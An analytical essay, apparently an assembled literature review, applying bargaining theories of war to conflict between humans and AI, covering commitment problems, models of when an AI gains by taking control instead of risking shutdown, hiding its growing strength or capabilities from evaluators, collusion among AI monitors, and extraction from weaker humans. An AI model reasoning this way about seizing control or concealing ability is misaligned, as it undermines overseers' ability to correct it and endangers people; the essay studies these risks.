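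Words alone are unconvincing in real crises for the same reason. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected Russia to bluster whether it meant to fight or not. A state can be more convincing if it does something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but mobilising may itself start the war.

Greater intelligence doesn't clearly make a bargain easier to reach, because a smarter agent is better both at working out what its opponent is hiding and at hiding things itself. But secrets don't always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly chance.

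Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that secrets are a poor explanation for some wars. After a few years of civil war, each side usually knows the other's strength and determination quite well, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give him that much. In the simple model, a state that knows exactly what would satisfy its opponent always prefers conceding that to fighting, however much it is, so something else must sometimes make the concession worthless.

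### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later have a reason to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for Tat can't keep the peace between them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

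Large advantages to striking first have the same effect on states. Suppose A's chance of winning is 85% if it attacks first and 55% if B does, and each side still loses 0.1 from fighting. A will now give up a surprise attack only for a share of at least 0.75, but B will leave A no more than 0.65. No division keeps both from attacking, although both would still prefer many divisions to a war. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself, since European states had lived in peace for years with the weapons they had in 1914. But a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals, which makes secrets and bluffs more likely to lead to war.

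Some prizes also seem impossible to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed sharing it between the candidates. Fearon considers this a weak explanation for war, because one side can usually pay the other or give way on something else. Mafia bosses have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. Powell argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. The sides could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would, but the loser might then fight anyway.

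Powell adds that buying weapons every year to deter each other may eventually cost two sides more than a single war that removes the threat. People who had to guard against a dangerous AI forever would face that kind of expense, and so would an AI that had to guard against people.

### When one side is growing stronger

The commitment problem that matters most for AI comes from changes in strength. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 in each of two periods, and both sides value the periods equally. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war now and would have a 90% chance later. War leaves each side 0.1 worse off per period, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps everything in the second. If humans fight now, they expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total.

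If the humans wait, the AI can offer them at most everything now, which is worth 1. In the second period, the AI can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it won't accept less, and the humans get at most 0.2. Waiting therefore gives them at most 1.2 in total. They do better to attack, even though the AI has offered them everything it can today.

Both sides would be better off with a different deal. If humans got 0.8 in each period, they would have 1.6 in total, and the AI would have 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it expects from a war now. But to keep this deal once it was strong, the AI would have to accept 0.2 when it could get 0.8 by fighting. Humans expect this, so they don't believe its promise to keep the deal. This war can happen even if neither side is mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later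 attack.

Even 0.2 may be too high, because in Fearon's own version the side that has grown stronger sets the later terms. It would offer humans only what they could expect from a war, which is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

| AI's chance of winning later | Humans' total if they fight now | If they wait and get the best later deal | If they wait and the AI sets the terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
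| 60% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

So a large, sudden rise in the AI's strength gives humans a reason to fight, but a modest one doesn't. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars over first-strike advantages and over territory that would make its owner stronger. In 1939, for example, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands partly because it thought he would use them to press for more.

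An AI that foresees an attack has good reason to hide how strong it is becoming. If humans think its chances will stay at 20%, it might get 0.2 now and at least 0.8 later, five times what it expects from a war today. It could also strike first, but this would be worthwhile only if surprise improved its odds, since a war now is otherwise worth 0.2 to it whoever starts it. Fearon mentions a better option, which is for the rising side to limit its own growth. If the AI let humans hold its later chances to 40%, both could do better than by fighting. Humans would need some way to check that it had kept to this limit.

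Humans might "attack" by switching the AI off while they still can, and if they lose less than 0.1 by doing so, they have even more reason to act early. Humans might also fight one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states competing over AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### A war between AIs and humans

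Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that the common causes of war would be unusually strong between AIs and people. He considers only AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate other agents' decisions, and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much weaker AIs because they couldn't fight a war, and much stronger ones because they would have no more reason to bargain with us than a person has to bargain with an anthill. He thinks the range between these extremes is wide.

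A single AI, many copies of one, or a group of different AIs could gather enough power to fight without having a country or a government. The result might look more like a civil war or a guerrilla campaign than a war between states. Goldstein suggests that AIs might begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money for common projects, and eventually set up their own police.

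He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to an AI's chances in a war, and there would be no earlier wars like it to learn from. Much of the fighting might be digital, and biological weapons might have no effect on an AI. People also can't easily see how an AI reaches its decisions or predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.

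But uncertainty alone doesn't cause disagreement, since two sides that know nothing might both put their chances of winning at 50%. Goldstein accepts this but gives other reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AIs may analyse evidence differently from humans, and each side may bluff. He also thinks many people will assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools, and so will be certain of winning. This last reason seems the strongest, because people who think they can't lose will see no need to bargain.

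Goldstein's second cause of war is the shift in power described above. He expects AIs to improve as developers spend more on data and computing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and to improve faster still if they help design their successors. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a sudden shift of this kind. Some of the things AIs and people might bargain over would also change their relative strength. For example, letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little harder to resist, and an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute.

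The third cause is a lack of focal points, which would make a war harder to limit once it had begun. A focal point is an obvious place to stop that both sides can recognise without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who have to pick the same number without talking tend to choose 1. Armies similarly stop at rivers and coastlines, or tacitly agree not to use poison gas. Goldstein describes the choice with these payoffs, listing one side's payoff first and its opponent's second.

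| | Opponent limits the war | Opponent fights without limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Fight without limits | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but with these figures a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies have some reason to expect restraint, because each side has cities and civilians that the other could hit in return. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where people couldn't attack them without killing their own civilians. People would then find it hard to protect human civilians by offering to spare AI ones.

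Goldstein also worries that AIs would decide too fast for people to respond carefully, and that politicians might blame AIs for unemployment and start a war as a distraction.

His remedies address these causes. Better tests of AI capabilities, war games, and research into how AIs reason would help the sides agree about who would win. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities, including a ban on AIs improving AIs, would prevent sudden shifts in power. People could create focal points by keeping military and civilian AIs separate, giving AIs physical bodies, or even granting them a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests trading more with AIs and giving them either citizenship in existing democracies or a democratic state of their own, since democracies rarely fight one another.

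Some of these remedies conflict with others. Goldstein wants AIs to differ in design and to identify with different countries, so that they find it hard to unite against people. But a bargain needs someone who can make promises for the AIs and ensure that they keep them, and AIs that can't unite may have no such representative. An AI state would solve this by giving them the organisation that he otherwise hopes to prevent. The limit on capabilities conflicts less with the other remedies, though humans would have to impose it before the AIs were strong enough to refuse.

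Readers of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* questioned its assumptions. One doubted that either side would be united, and Goldstein replied that a group of AIs need only act together well enough to compete with human states. Another liked the argument but disagreed that human-level power covers a wide range. If AIs pass through that range quickly, there will be little time to bargain, and their rapid growth will be the kind that makes bargains fail. A third compared a dangerous AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein's AIs can understand an offer and respond to it, so the comparison doesn't suit them, though it may suit an AI so strong that no offer could interest it.

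### The confrontation question

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI that people might shut down would do better to take control from them. The AI earns 1 in each period while it is running. If it cooperates, people have a chance s of switching it off for good in each period. If it takes control, it pays a cost c, earns nothing in that first period, and then runs for ever in safety. With a discount factor of d, the amount it gains by taking control is

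d/(1 − d) − c − 1/(1 − d(1 − s))

If the discount factor is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1%, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' earnings and control is worth 99 minus the cost of taking it. The AI should take control if this costs less than about 49 periods' earnings. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the limit is only about 3.7. If both figures are 50%, the AI should cooperate even if taking control costs nothing. In Saklakov's formula, the choice therefore depends on the AI's patience and the cost of taking control, although he also claims that misaligned AIs would almost always favour taking control.

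Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would lose by taking control, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. If the AI would gain, it should attack people who trust it, so people who know this should shut it down first. He says that peace also fails when the gain is exactly zero, but that requires people to assume that an AI with nothing to gain will attack anyway. Even when the AI would lose, peace isn't guaranteed, because people who wrongly think it would gain may still shut it down. Saklakov warns that the gain could be too hard to calculate for a complex system.

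In the model, a takeover always succeeds. Suppose c is 20 in the first example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown. Taking control is then worth 79 and cooperation about 50. If a takeover could fail and leave the AI with nothing, it would need a chance of success above 71% to be worth trying.

In Saklakov's model, control also brings the AI nothing except safety from shutdown. If people would never switch it off, s is zero and the formula gives −c − 1, so the AI has no reason to take over. This leaves out the paperclip-maker's main motive, getting more resources. The model's well-aligned AI is peaceful by assumption too, because Saklakov represents its values as a prohibitive cost of taking control.

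People in the model can't offer the AI anything, because the risk of shutdown stays the same whatever it does. If they could lower that risk from 1% to 0.25% in the example with a cost of 20, cooperation would be worth about 80, slightly more than the 79 from a takeover that was certain to succeed. So a peaceful deal exists, as Fearon would expect. But people would have to keep their promise not to shut the AI down, and they would have a reason to break it if the AI seemed to be getting stronger.

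### Whether superintelligences could keep their promises

Some people think commitment problems are a human weakness that superintelligences would overcome. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the first has a 70% chance of winning a war between them. They could agree on those odds, perhaps by simulating the war, and then build a successor that weights their goals 70 to 30. Each would check that the other didn't tamper with the design, and both would hand over everything they had to the successor. Neither would have a promise to break later, because the successor would want to carry out the agreement.

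The first objection is that each AI has to know what it is dealing with. One could show the other its program, but the program might be a fake, and a more capable AI could produce a better fake. Watching the successor being built helps, though each would still have to be sure that the other had not kept weapons or copies of itself elsewhere.

A second objection is that an AI may lose an advantage by revealing it. Suppose two AIs seem evenly matched, but one has secretly found a flaw in the other's defences that gives it an 80% chance of winning a war. If its losses from fighting would equal 10% of what is at stake, it can expect to gain 70% on average, so it should refuse an even split. To justify a larger share, it would have to reveal the flaw, which the other AI could then repair. Even hinting at an advantage would prompt the other AI to look for it. Japan had the same difficulty before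 its war with Russia in 1904.

The optimists answer that the second AI could commit in advance to concede more if the claim proves true, and that a neutral checker both AIs had helped build could examine the evidence. This would work if the checker could enforce its decision, but to do that it would need control of both sides' resources before either side knew the terms. An AI whose secret was a way to deceive the checker would gladly agree to this, so an AI that suspected such a secret would refuse.

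Optimists also say that agents who waste resources on a war both could have avoided are not fully rational. This may be true only by definition, like the claim that intelligent agents are peaceful. It also leaves open whether a very capable AI could make binding promises.

People couldn't merge with an AI in this way, but they might not have to. In the two-period example, the only promise in doubt was the AI's promise to accept a small share after it became strong. If people could examine the AI and confirm that it would keep its word, they would have no reason to attack, and the AI would get 0.4 instead of 0.2. But the AI couldn't examine people's intentions in the same way, so it would still have to decide whether to believe their promise not to switch it off.

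## When one side is much stronger than the other

The engineer J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that machines far more productive than we are would benefit from trading with us because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it gives up least to make, even if others can make it faster. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who pays an accountant for a tax return she could do herself, because her time is worth more spent on legal work.

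Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 10 machines or mine 10 tonnes of zinc, while a person can design a tenth of a machine or mine one tonne. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up a whole design for each tonne it mines, while a person gives up only a tenth of one. If they trade half a design for each tonne, the AI can get 10 tonnes for five designs, which take it half an hour, instead of spending an hour mining. The ten people who mine the zinc get five designs for an hour's work, when they could have made only one themselves in that time.

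Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, two researchers on AI risk, pointed out in 2016 that an agent will trade only if it expects to gain more that way than by coercion. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no contact, but not that it is better than coercion. In the example, the AI has to work for half an hour to get the zinc through trade. If it could seize the zinc in ten minutes, it would do better to steal. It would do better still to replace the miners if the land and energy that keep ten people alive could run a robot that mines 20 tonnes. Hall's argument works however large the gap in ability is, but it assumes that both sides keep what they start with.

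### Ants, mosquitoes and horses

People who expect an AI to take whatever it wants often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace and others reply that we would gladly hire ants if we could talk to them, an example Brennan-Marquez borrowed from Grace. On one rough estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5. We can't get that service by force, since all we can do to ants is kill them and take back a few crumbs. On this view, we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, and an AI wouldn't have that problem with us.

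But trading with ants would take more than communication. The ants would also have to keep their promises and work reliably, and we would have to lack a more efficient way to get the same work done. A very capable AI would probably have a more efficient alternative to us. We can already communicate with dogs well enough to reward them for good behaviour, but we own them and have bred them to want what we want, and we mostly don't bargain with them.

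Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. His example is the horse, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. People kept some horses because they liked them, and an AI that enjoyed having humans around might keep some of us too, but that would depend on its goals rather than on anything we could sell it.

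Humans also don't trade with mosquitoes, though both sides would gain if we gave them stored cattle blood and they stopped biting people. Someone objected that humans may soon be able to exterminate mosquitoes. The person who had suggested the trade replied that better technology would also make blood cheaper. Anyone who expects extermination to become the better option therefore has to explain why its cost would fall faster than the cost of blood.

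One explanation is that extermination uses resources only once, while the mosquitoes need feeding forever. Suppose extermination takes 100 units of resources and supplying blood takes 2 units a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, supplying blood forever has a present value of 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40 units, so trade takes fewer resources. At 0.99, the present value is 200 units, so extermination takes fewer. Patience therefore favors exterminating the weaker side here, although it favored honesty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

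The stronger side may also refuse a favorable deal because it doesn't think the weaker side is entitled to anything. If ant poison costs $20 and the ants offer to leave a house for $1, the owner would save $19 by paying. But many owners would see the offer as extortion, and paying might encourage other ants to move in. An AI that thought it had a better claim to the Earth than we do might respond to our offers the same way.

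### Why strong countries trade with weak ones

The economist Garett Jones has suggested that a superintelligence might trade with humans, because powerful people and countries already trade with much weaker ones even though they could often take what they want. The United States, for example, could probably conquer Mexico but buys its goods instead.

One reply is that conquest is unprofitable today because most of what an economy produces comes from people's work. An invader can seize land and factories, but would struggle to make millions of hostile people work well, and killing them would destroy the most valuable part of the country. AI could change this. If AIs can do any job, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to run an AI that does the same work, and people will live mainly on income from their property, which is much easier to steal than skill. A conqueror could then replace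 the population with copies of its own AIs and lose very little production.

This reply seems right, and it applies to human governments too, since a country with enough AIs would have less reason to leave a weaker neighbour alone. Today's peaceful trade is therefore poor evidence about a world in which human labour is worth very little. Conquest wouldn't necessarily benefit the stronger country, though, because the neighbour might have AIs and weapons of its own.

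Strong countries also use trade to put pressure on weak ones. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) describes how the United States and China influence other countries by threatening to suspend trade or financial relationships. The more a small country specialises to suit a powerful partner, the more it gains from the relationship and the harder that partner is to replace. The paper suggests that small countries can protect themselves by making their economies less exposed. People who came to rely on a few AIs for food, medicine and money would be in a similar position, and an AI could win large concessions from them by threatening to stop work.

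### Punishment and flight

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that even an AI with no concern for people would usually stop short of taking everything. He begins with an AI that people can still punish, then makes it stronger in stages.

In his first model, an AI needs zinc and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. They punish it only if that costs less than putting up with the theft. Suppose a theft would cost people 50. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost them 20, they will do it, so an AI that expects this buys the zinc. If punishment would cost them 80, they do nothing, and the AI steals.

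Thompson concludes that people may rightly tolerate some theft by AIs, just as they tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. A clever AI could exploit this by keeping each theft small. If punishment costs 20, it could steal 15 at a time, and people would lose by punishing any single theft. They might still punish one to discourage the next, but Thompson's model includes only one theft, so we can't use it to work out whether that would be worthwhile.

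Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If the AI tries to take everything, people will move what they can to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes only as much as they will put up with. He calls this a "market for theft".

The market protects people only if some rival AI takes less from them, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. Even then, it protects only what people can move, which excludes mines and farmland. Thompson accepts that people would have no escape if the AIs colluded, as pricing algorithms have already learned to do.

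### Taxing instead of stealing

An AI with no serious rivals might still hold back if it expected to rule for a long time. Thompson bases this argument on the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 explanation of why subjects may prefer a bandit who settles down to one who keeps moving. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to someone else. A bandit who controls the same place every year gains from its prosperity, so he takes a regular share and leaves people enough to make work worthwhile. He may even protect them from other robbers.

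Let S be what an AI gets by stealing everything in the first year. Let s be what it gets in each later year, once people have little reason to produce anything. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every year, and d is its discount factor. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − d), and stealing is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging shows that the AI should tax when

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

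The right side is the extra amount it gets this year by stealing, and the left side is the fall in its yearly loot, discounted because it comes later. If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the condition is 95d ≥ 70, so d must be at least about 0.74. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be this patient, since it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan.

In his model, s is lower than T because people who have just lost everything produce less. That is reasonable if only people can work the mines. But an AI that takes over the mines could put robots in them, and s should include whatever the robots produce.

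| Yearly yield after stealing (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing to be better |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | No discount factor is high enough |

Once s is at least as large as T, stealing brings in more in the first year and no less in any later year, so people aren't protected however patient the stronger side is. If s is higher than T, patience makes things worse for them because it increases the advantage of stealing over taxing. With s = 40, stealing is worth 80 more than taxing at a discount factor of 0.5, and 1,060 more at 0.99.

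Thompson suggests that humans might keep producing zinc even if the AI could mine better, because its computing power might have more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it fails for the same reason as before if the AI can build a simple mining robot that uses fewer resources than a human miner. The AI might also look exactly like Olson's settled bandit for years, taxing people while it builds the robots, and then seize the mines when the robots are ready.

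Thompson warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power. In his model, short-sighted AIs are the ones that steal everything. This is a good objection when an AI already controls people, but a weaker one when it would need years of preparation to gain control, because a short-sighted agent may never start preparing.

Even when taxing people is the AI's best option, the result may be grim for them. Suppose people produce 100 without taxes, and output falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. The AI collects the most at a rate of 50%, when people produce 50 and keep 25. Thompson also argues that a patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what they produced over time, and that self-interest would discourage pointless cruelty. But self-interest would give the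 AI no reason to look after someone who will never produce anything again, such as a retired person or someone too ill ever to work.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people and so has no reason to preserve them. He adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People who expect robbery can choose to produce only what they need to survive, which leaves the AI little worth stealing. But the AI can pay them in advance to produce more.

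Suppose the goods are worth E to the AI, and it would get I by ignoring people and doing something else. The AI should pay if its discount factor is at least I/E. If E is 60 and I is 30, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. If it could get 57 elsewhere, it needs at least 0.95. If it could get more than 60 elsewhere, it has no reason to pay.

Unlike a strike, this form of resistance doesn't need much organisation, because a person who expects to lose any surplus has no reason to produce one. But the AI in the model can't threaten people to make them work, whereas slave owners have often forced people to produce far more than they needed to survive, without paying in advance. Thompson is right that nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet, but the model also lets the AI seize only zinc and not the zinc mines, which a strong agent can take too.

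Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and the AI is short-sighted. That would make it fairly unlikely if the AI needed human labour. But the table shows that if the AI didn't need human labour, a patient AI could ruin people as readily as a short-sighted one.

He only briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, but that its work might cause terrible pollution and people might bribe it to stop. If it needed nothing they had, though, they would seem to have nothing to bribe it with. An AI might also have no use for human workers but still want the land they live on.

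### How much leverage people need

Thompson asks when an AI would stop short of taking everything. The philosopher Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people would be at least as well off as they were before AI existed. Under a peace agreement, humans could still end up worse off than that, with less land and energy than they have now, because an agreement only has to leave each side better off than it would be if the negotiations failed.

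In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI raises the productivity of the resources people keep, so they can live as well as before with less. If those resources become five times as productive, people need a fifth of the total, and at 50 times they need only 2%.

An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them that share only if they have enough leverage, meaning they can withhold something it needs or harm it. Let D be the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without people's cooperation, and C the further fraction that people could destroy or prevent in a conflict. If human-held resources are k times as productive as before, people can be as well off as before only if D + C is greater than 1/k. With k = 5, they must be able to deprive the AI of more than 20% of its output.

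| Output the AI would lose without people's help (D) | Further cost people can impose (C) | Could people get a fifth of the resources? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | Yes |
| 10% | 0 | No |
| 10% | 15% | Yes |
| 0 | 15% | No |
| 0 | 25% | Yes |

The last two rows describe an AI that no longer needs people. Keeping a fifth of the resources for itself would raise its output by a fifth, so it leaves them to people only if it would lose more than that by taking them. Suppose people could sabotage production worth 25 when the AI produces 100. If the AI grows until it produces 1,000, the same sabotage destroys only 2.5% of its output. The AI would then leave people less than 2.5% of the resources, which would be enough for them only if those resources were more than 40 times as productive as before.

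Whether people lose their leverage therefore depends on how fast several things change relative to one another. Mohseni assumes the most important of these changes rather than deriving them from the model. He assumes that as AIs become more capable, they will need people less, and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AIs produce. Both assumptions are plausible, but D might never reach zero if new kinds of work kept appearing that only people could do.

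Leverage makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the AI bargains so well that people get only just enough to accept, and that they would be half as well off as before AI if negotiations failed. Under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, with k = 5, they would accept about 8% of the resources, although they need 20% to live as well as before. This can happen even if the AI depends on them completely, provided 8% is enough to keep them working. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. An agreement good for both sides was possible in 62% of the combinations without the AI caring about people at all, but the two sides reached one in only 37% of the combinations. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions, so they aren't estimates of what will happen.

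### Whether a little kindness is enough

Once people have no leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. In Mohseni's model, the AI gives a weight between 0 and 1 to human welfare and the rest to its own goal. Suppose it no longer needs people and has all the bargaining power. To leave them a fifth of the resources, it must give their welfare a weight of about 0.35 if it can produce 1 unit of what it wants from the whole stock, about 0.84 if it can produce 10 units, and about 0.98 if it can produce 100. The exact numbers depend on how Mohseni measures welfare, but the required weight approaches 1 as the AI becomes more productive, because the AI gives up more of what it wants with each resource it leaves to people.

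That result holds only if the AI can never get enough of what it wants and its use for resources grows faster than people's. If AI raises people's productivity as fast as its own grows, the required weight stops rising.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks much less kindness would be enough for an AI to spare humanity. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing everyone would give an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, because the rest of the universe is so large. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on animals, fictional characters and gods they doubt exist. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because restraint might put AIs at risk of losing if they were fighting one another, or fighting us while they were still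 weak.

Whether an AI should give up a billionth of the universe to keep humanity alive depends on whether the most it would give up is a share of what it could have or a fixed amount. If it would give up as much as a millionth of whatever it could have, it should spare us. If it would give up at most a million paperclips, it should take the Earth as well, because a billionth of the universe would make vastly more than that. Soares doubts that developers could reliably give an AI even a little concern for people. He adds that an AI with a slight interest in something like humans might replace us with a version it preferred.

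Mohseni raises a further problem with the hope that an AI with modest goals would be easy to live with. Such an AI may not need our resources, but people would probably want to be able to correct it, and correction could stop it from reaching even a modest goal. The AI would have to care about us more to accept more effective oversight.

### Which AIs spread, and which people have leverage

Kind AIs give up resources, so they may lose out to selfish ones. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Kind AIs leave 20% of their resources to people, while selfish AIs leave nothing but lose half of theirs if someone catches them. Selfish AIs lose more than 20% on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 40%, so they spread when the chance is lower than that.

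Keeping selfish AIs in check gets harder if AIs do the monitoring, because selfish monitors won't report other selfish AIs. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of selfish AIs if all the monitors were kind. With the same penalty, Mohseni's formula gives a tipping point at half the population, so selfish AIs die out if they start below half and take over if they start above it. He therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group of AIs they watch.

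Withdrawing a badly behaved AI also counts as a punishment in this model, but it helps only if the developer notices the behaviour. Mohseni shows that if people would shut down any AI they knew to be very capable, even a kind AI has a reason to hide its ability. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators would catch it hiding 30% of the time. Hiding is then worth 7 to it on average, so it should hide if the drawbacks of doing so add up to less than 7. Evaluators who catch an AI hiding its ability therefore can't conclude that its goals are bad. Mohseni advises against shutting AIs down on the basis of capability alone.

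Leverage also belongs to particular people rather than to humanity as a whole. If an AI can buy the same work from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Whoever controls something the AI can't buy elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Until the AI can produce 92% of its output without people's help, this group remains better off than before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. For everyone else to be better off, the AI must give their welfare a weight of 0.81 even when it can produce only half its output without help. Mohseni gets this gap by also assuming that everyone else bargains less well and has more to lose in a conflict.

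A strong agent may be able to use such divisions. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines when a powerful country does better to pressure a foreign company than its government. One advantage is that the company cares less than the government does about how giving in will affect the rest of the country. Similarly, an AI might find it easier to win over a chip manufacturer than to reach an agreement with everyone who depends on the chips.

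### Mitochondria, growth and law

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted for a long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy to cells, descend from bacteria, and most of their genes have moved into the nucleus of the host cell, giving the host control over them. Mohseni argues that the stronger partner in such cases either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work. If people survived because an AI controlled their reproduction, they would be in the position of livestock or pets.

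Economic growth is a better reason for hope, since a richer world needs a smaller share of its resources to support people. Mohseni accepts this but points out that the share being small doesn't give an AI a reason to spend it on them. An AI with no use or concern for people still gains by keeping the last 1% of resources for itself, unless people can make it lose more than that.

An AI might also get everything it wants without taking anything people have. Mohseni agrees that people would then be no worse off. But an AI that always wants more could harm people without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy until they couldn't afford food.

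Law could protect people for longer, as Salib and Goldstein hope. A legal system can punish even a strong agent for theft, which adds to C in Mohseni's condition. But someone has to enforce the law. If only another AI is strong enough to do it, people are safe only as long as that AI wants to protect them or its designers can make it obey.

### What a peaceful settlement would contain

Barnett expects AIs and people to compromise because both would lose by fighting. One critic accepted this for the sake of argument and asked how much people would get. In Fearon's model, an AI that is nearly certain to win a war should give up no more to avoid it than it would lose by fighting. If the AI would lose 0.01% of everything by fighting, people can get at most 0.01%.

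People could try to raise that figure by threatening to destroy things the AI wants. The critic doubted that even every nuclear weapon on Earth would be enough once an AI had spread so widely that nobody could switch it off. A few saboteurs could still force the AI to give up more for peace, but if the rest of humanity couldn't stop them, they could also make it less willing to deal with people.

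How bad a small share would be depends on the size of the whole. A thousandth of the Earth's land is about the area of Bangladesh, one of the most densely populated countries in the world, where about 170 million people live. Housing everyone alive today at that density would take about 5% of the Earth's land, and farms already use about 44% of the land that isn't desert, ice or bare rock. But a thousandth of the part of the universe that anyone could ever reach contains millions of galaxies.

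*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, imagines an AI that could almost certainly take over and offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe if they don't resist. It argues that people should accept, because they would probably lose a fight and get nothing. It also concedes that if 0.1% is a fair deal, efforts to give the AI good goals have already failed catastrophically.

People would also need to eat before they could benefit from a share of the galaxies. The critic pointed out that an AI trying to spread through space would want the Earth's resources most at the beginning, because a delay then would reduce how much it could reach later. So an AI might be most reluctant to share when people had nowhere else to live. It could offer them a rich future in return for hardship now, but they would have to trust it to keep that promise after it had become even stronger.

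Barnett accepts that a settlement might not happen. He told the critic that if AI transforms the world this century, he puts the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at about 5%, and he thinks it highly likely that people will trade with AIs whose values differ from ours. Even a settlement might save only some people, since an AI could keep its side of the bargain by supporting a small population in comfort.

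## What fiction, famous careers and statistics can show

Nobody has measured how often an AI would win a war against people or get away with fraud, so both sides look for examples. Many of the most familiar ones come from plays, novels and television.

### Three fictional villains

In Shakespeare's *Macbeth*, the murderer himself makes a good practical argument against murder. Three witches have told Macbeth, a Scottish general, that he will be king. Before he kills King Duncan, he says that he would act at once if the killing would end the matter, but that people who commit such crimes teach others to do the same to them. Some 45 years later, Hobbes made the same point about rebels.

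Macbeth has doubts about murdering King Duncan, but his wife talks him into it. He stabs Duncan, takes the throne, and has his friend Banquo killed because the witches promised the crown to Banquo's descendants. At a banquet, he rants at Banquo's ghost in front of his guests. He then has the nobleman Macduff's wife and children slaughtered, and Macduff comes back with an English army and cuts off his head.

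An agent without scruples would feel no guilt, so it wouldn't make a scene at dinner as Macbeth does. But Macbeth also makes two practical mistakes that a better planner would have avoided. He has Macduff's family killed, which is the kind of mistake Machiavelli described, because it creates a more dangerous enemy than it removes. He also trusts the witches' assurance that no man "of woman born" can harm him, and learns too late that Macduff's mother had a Caesarean.

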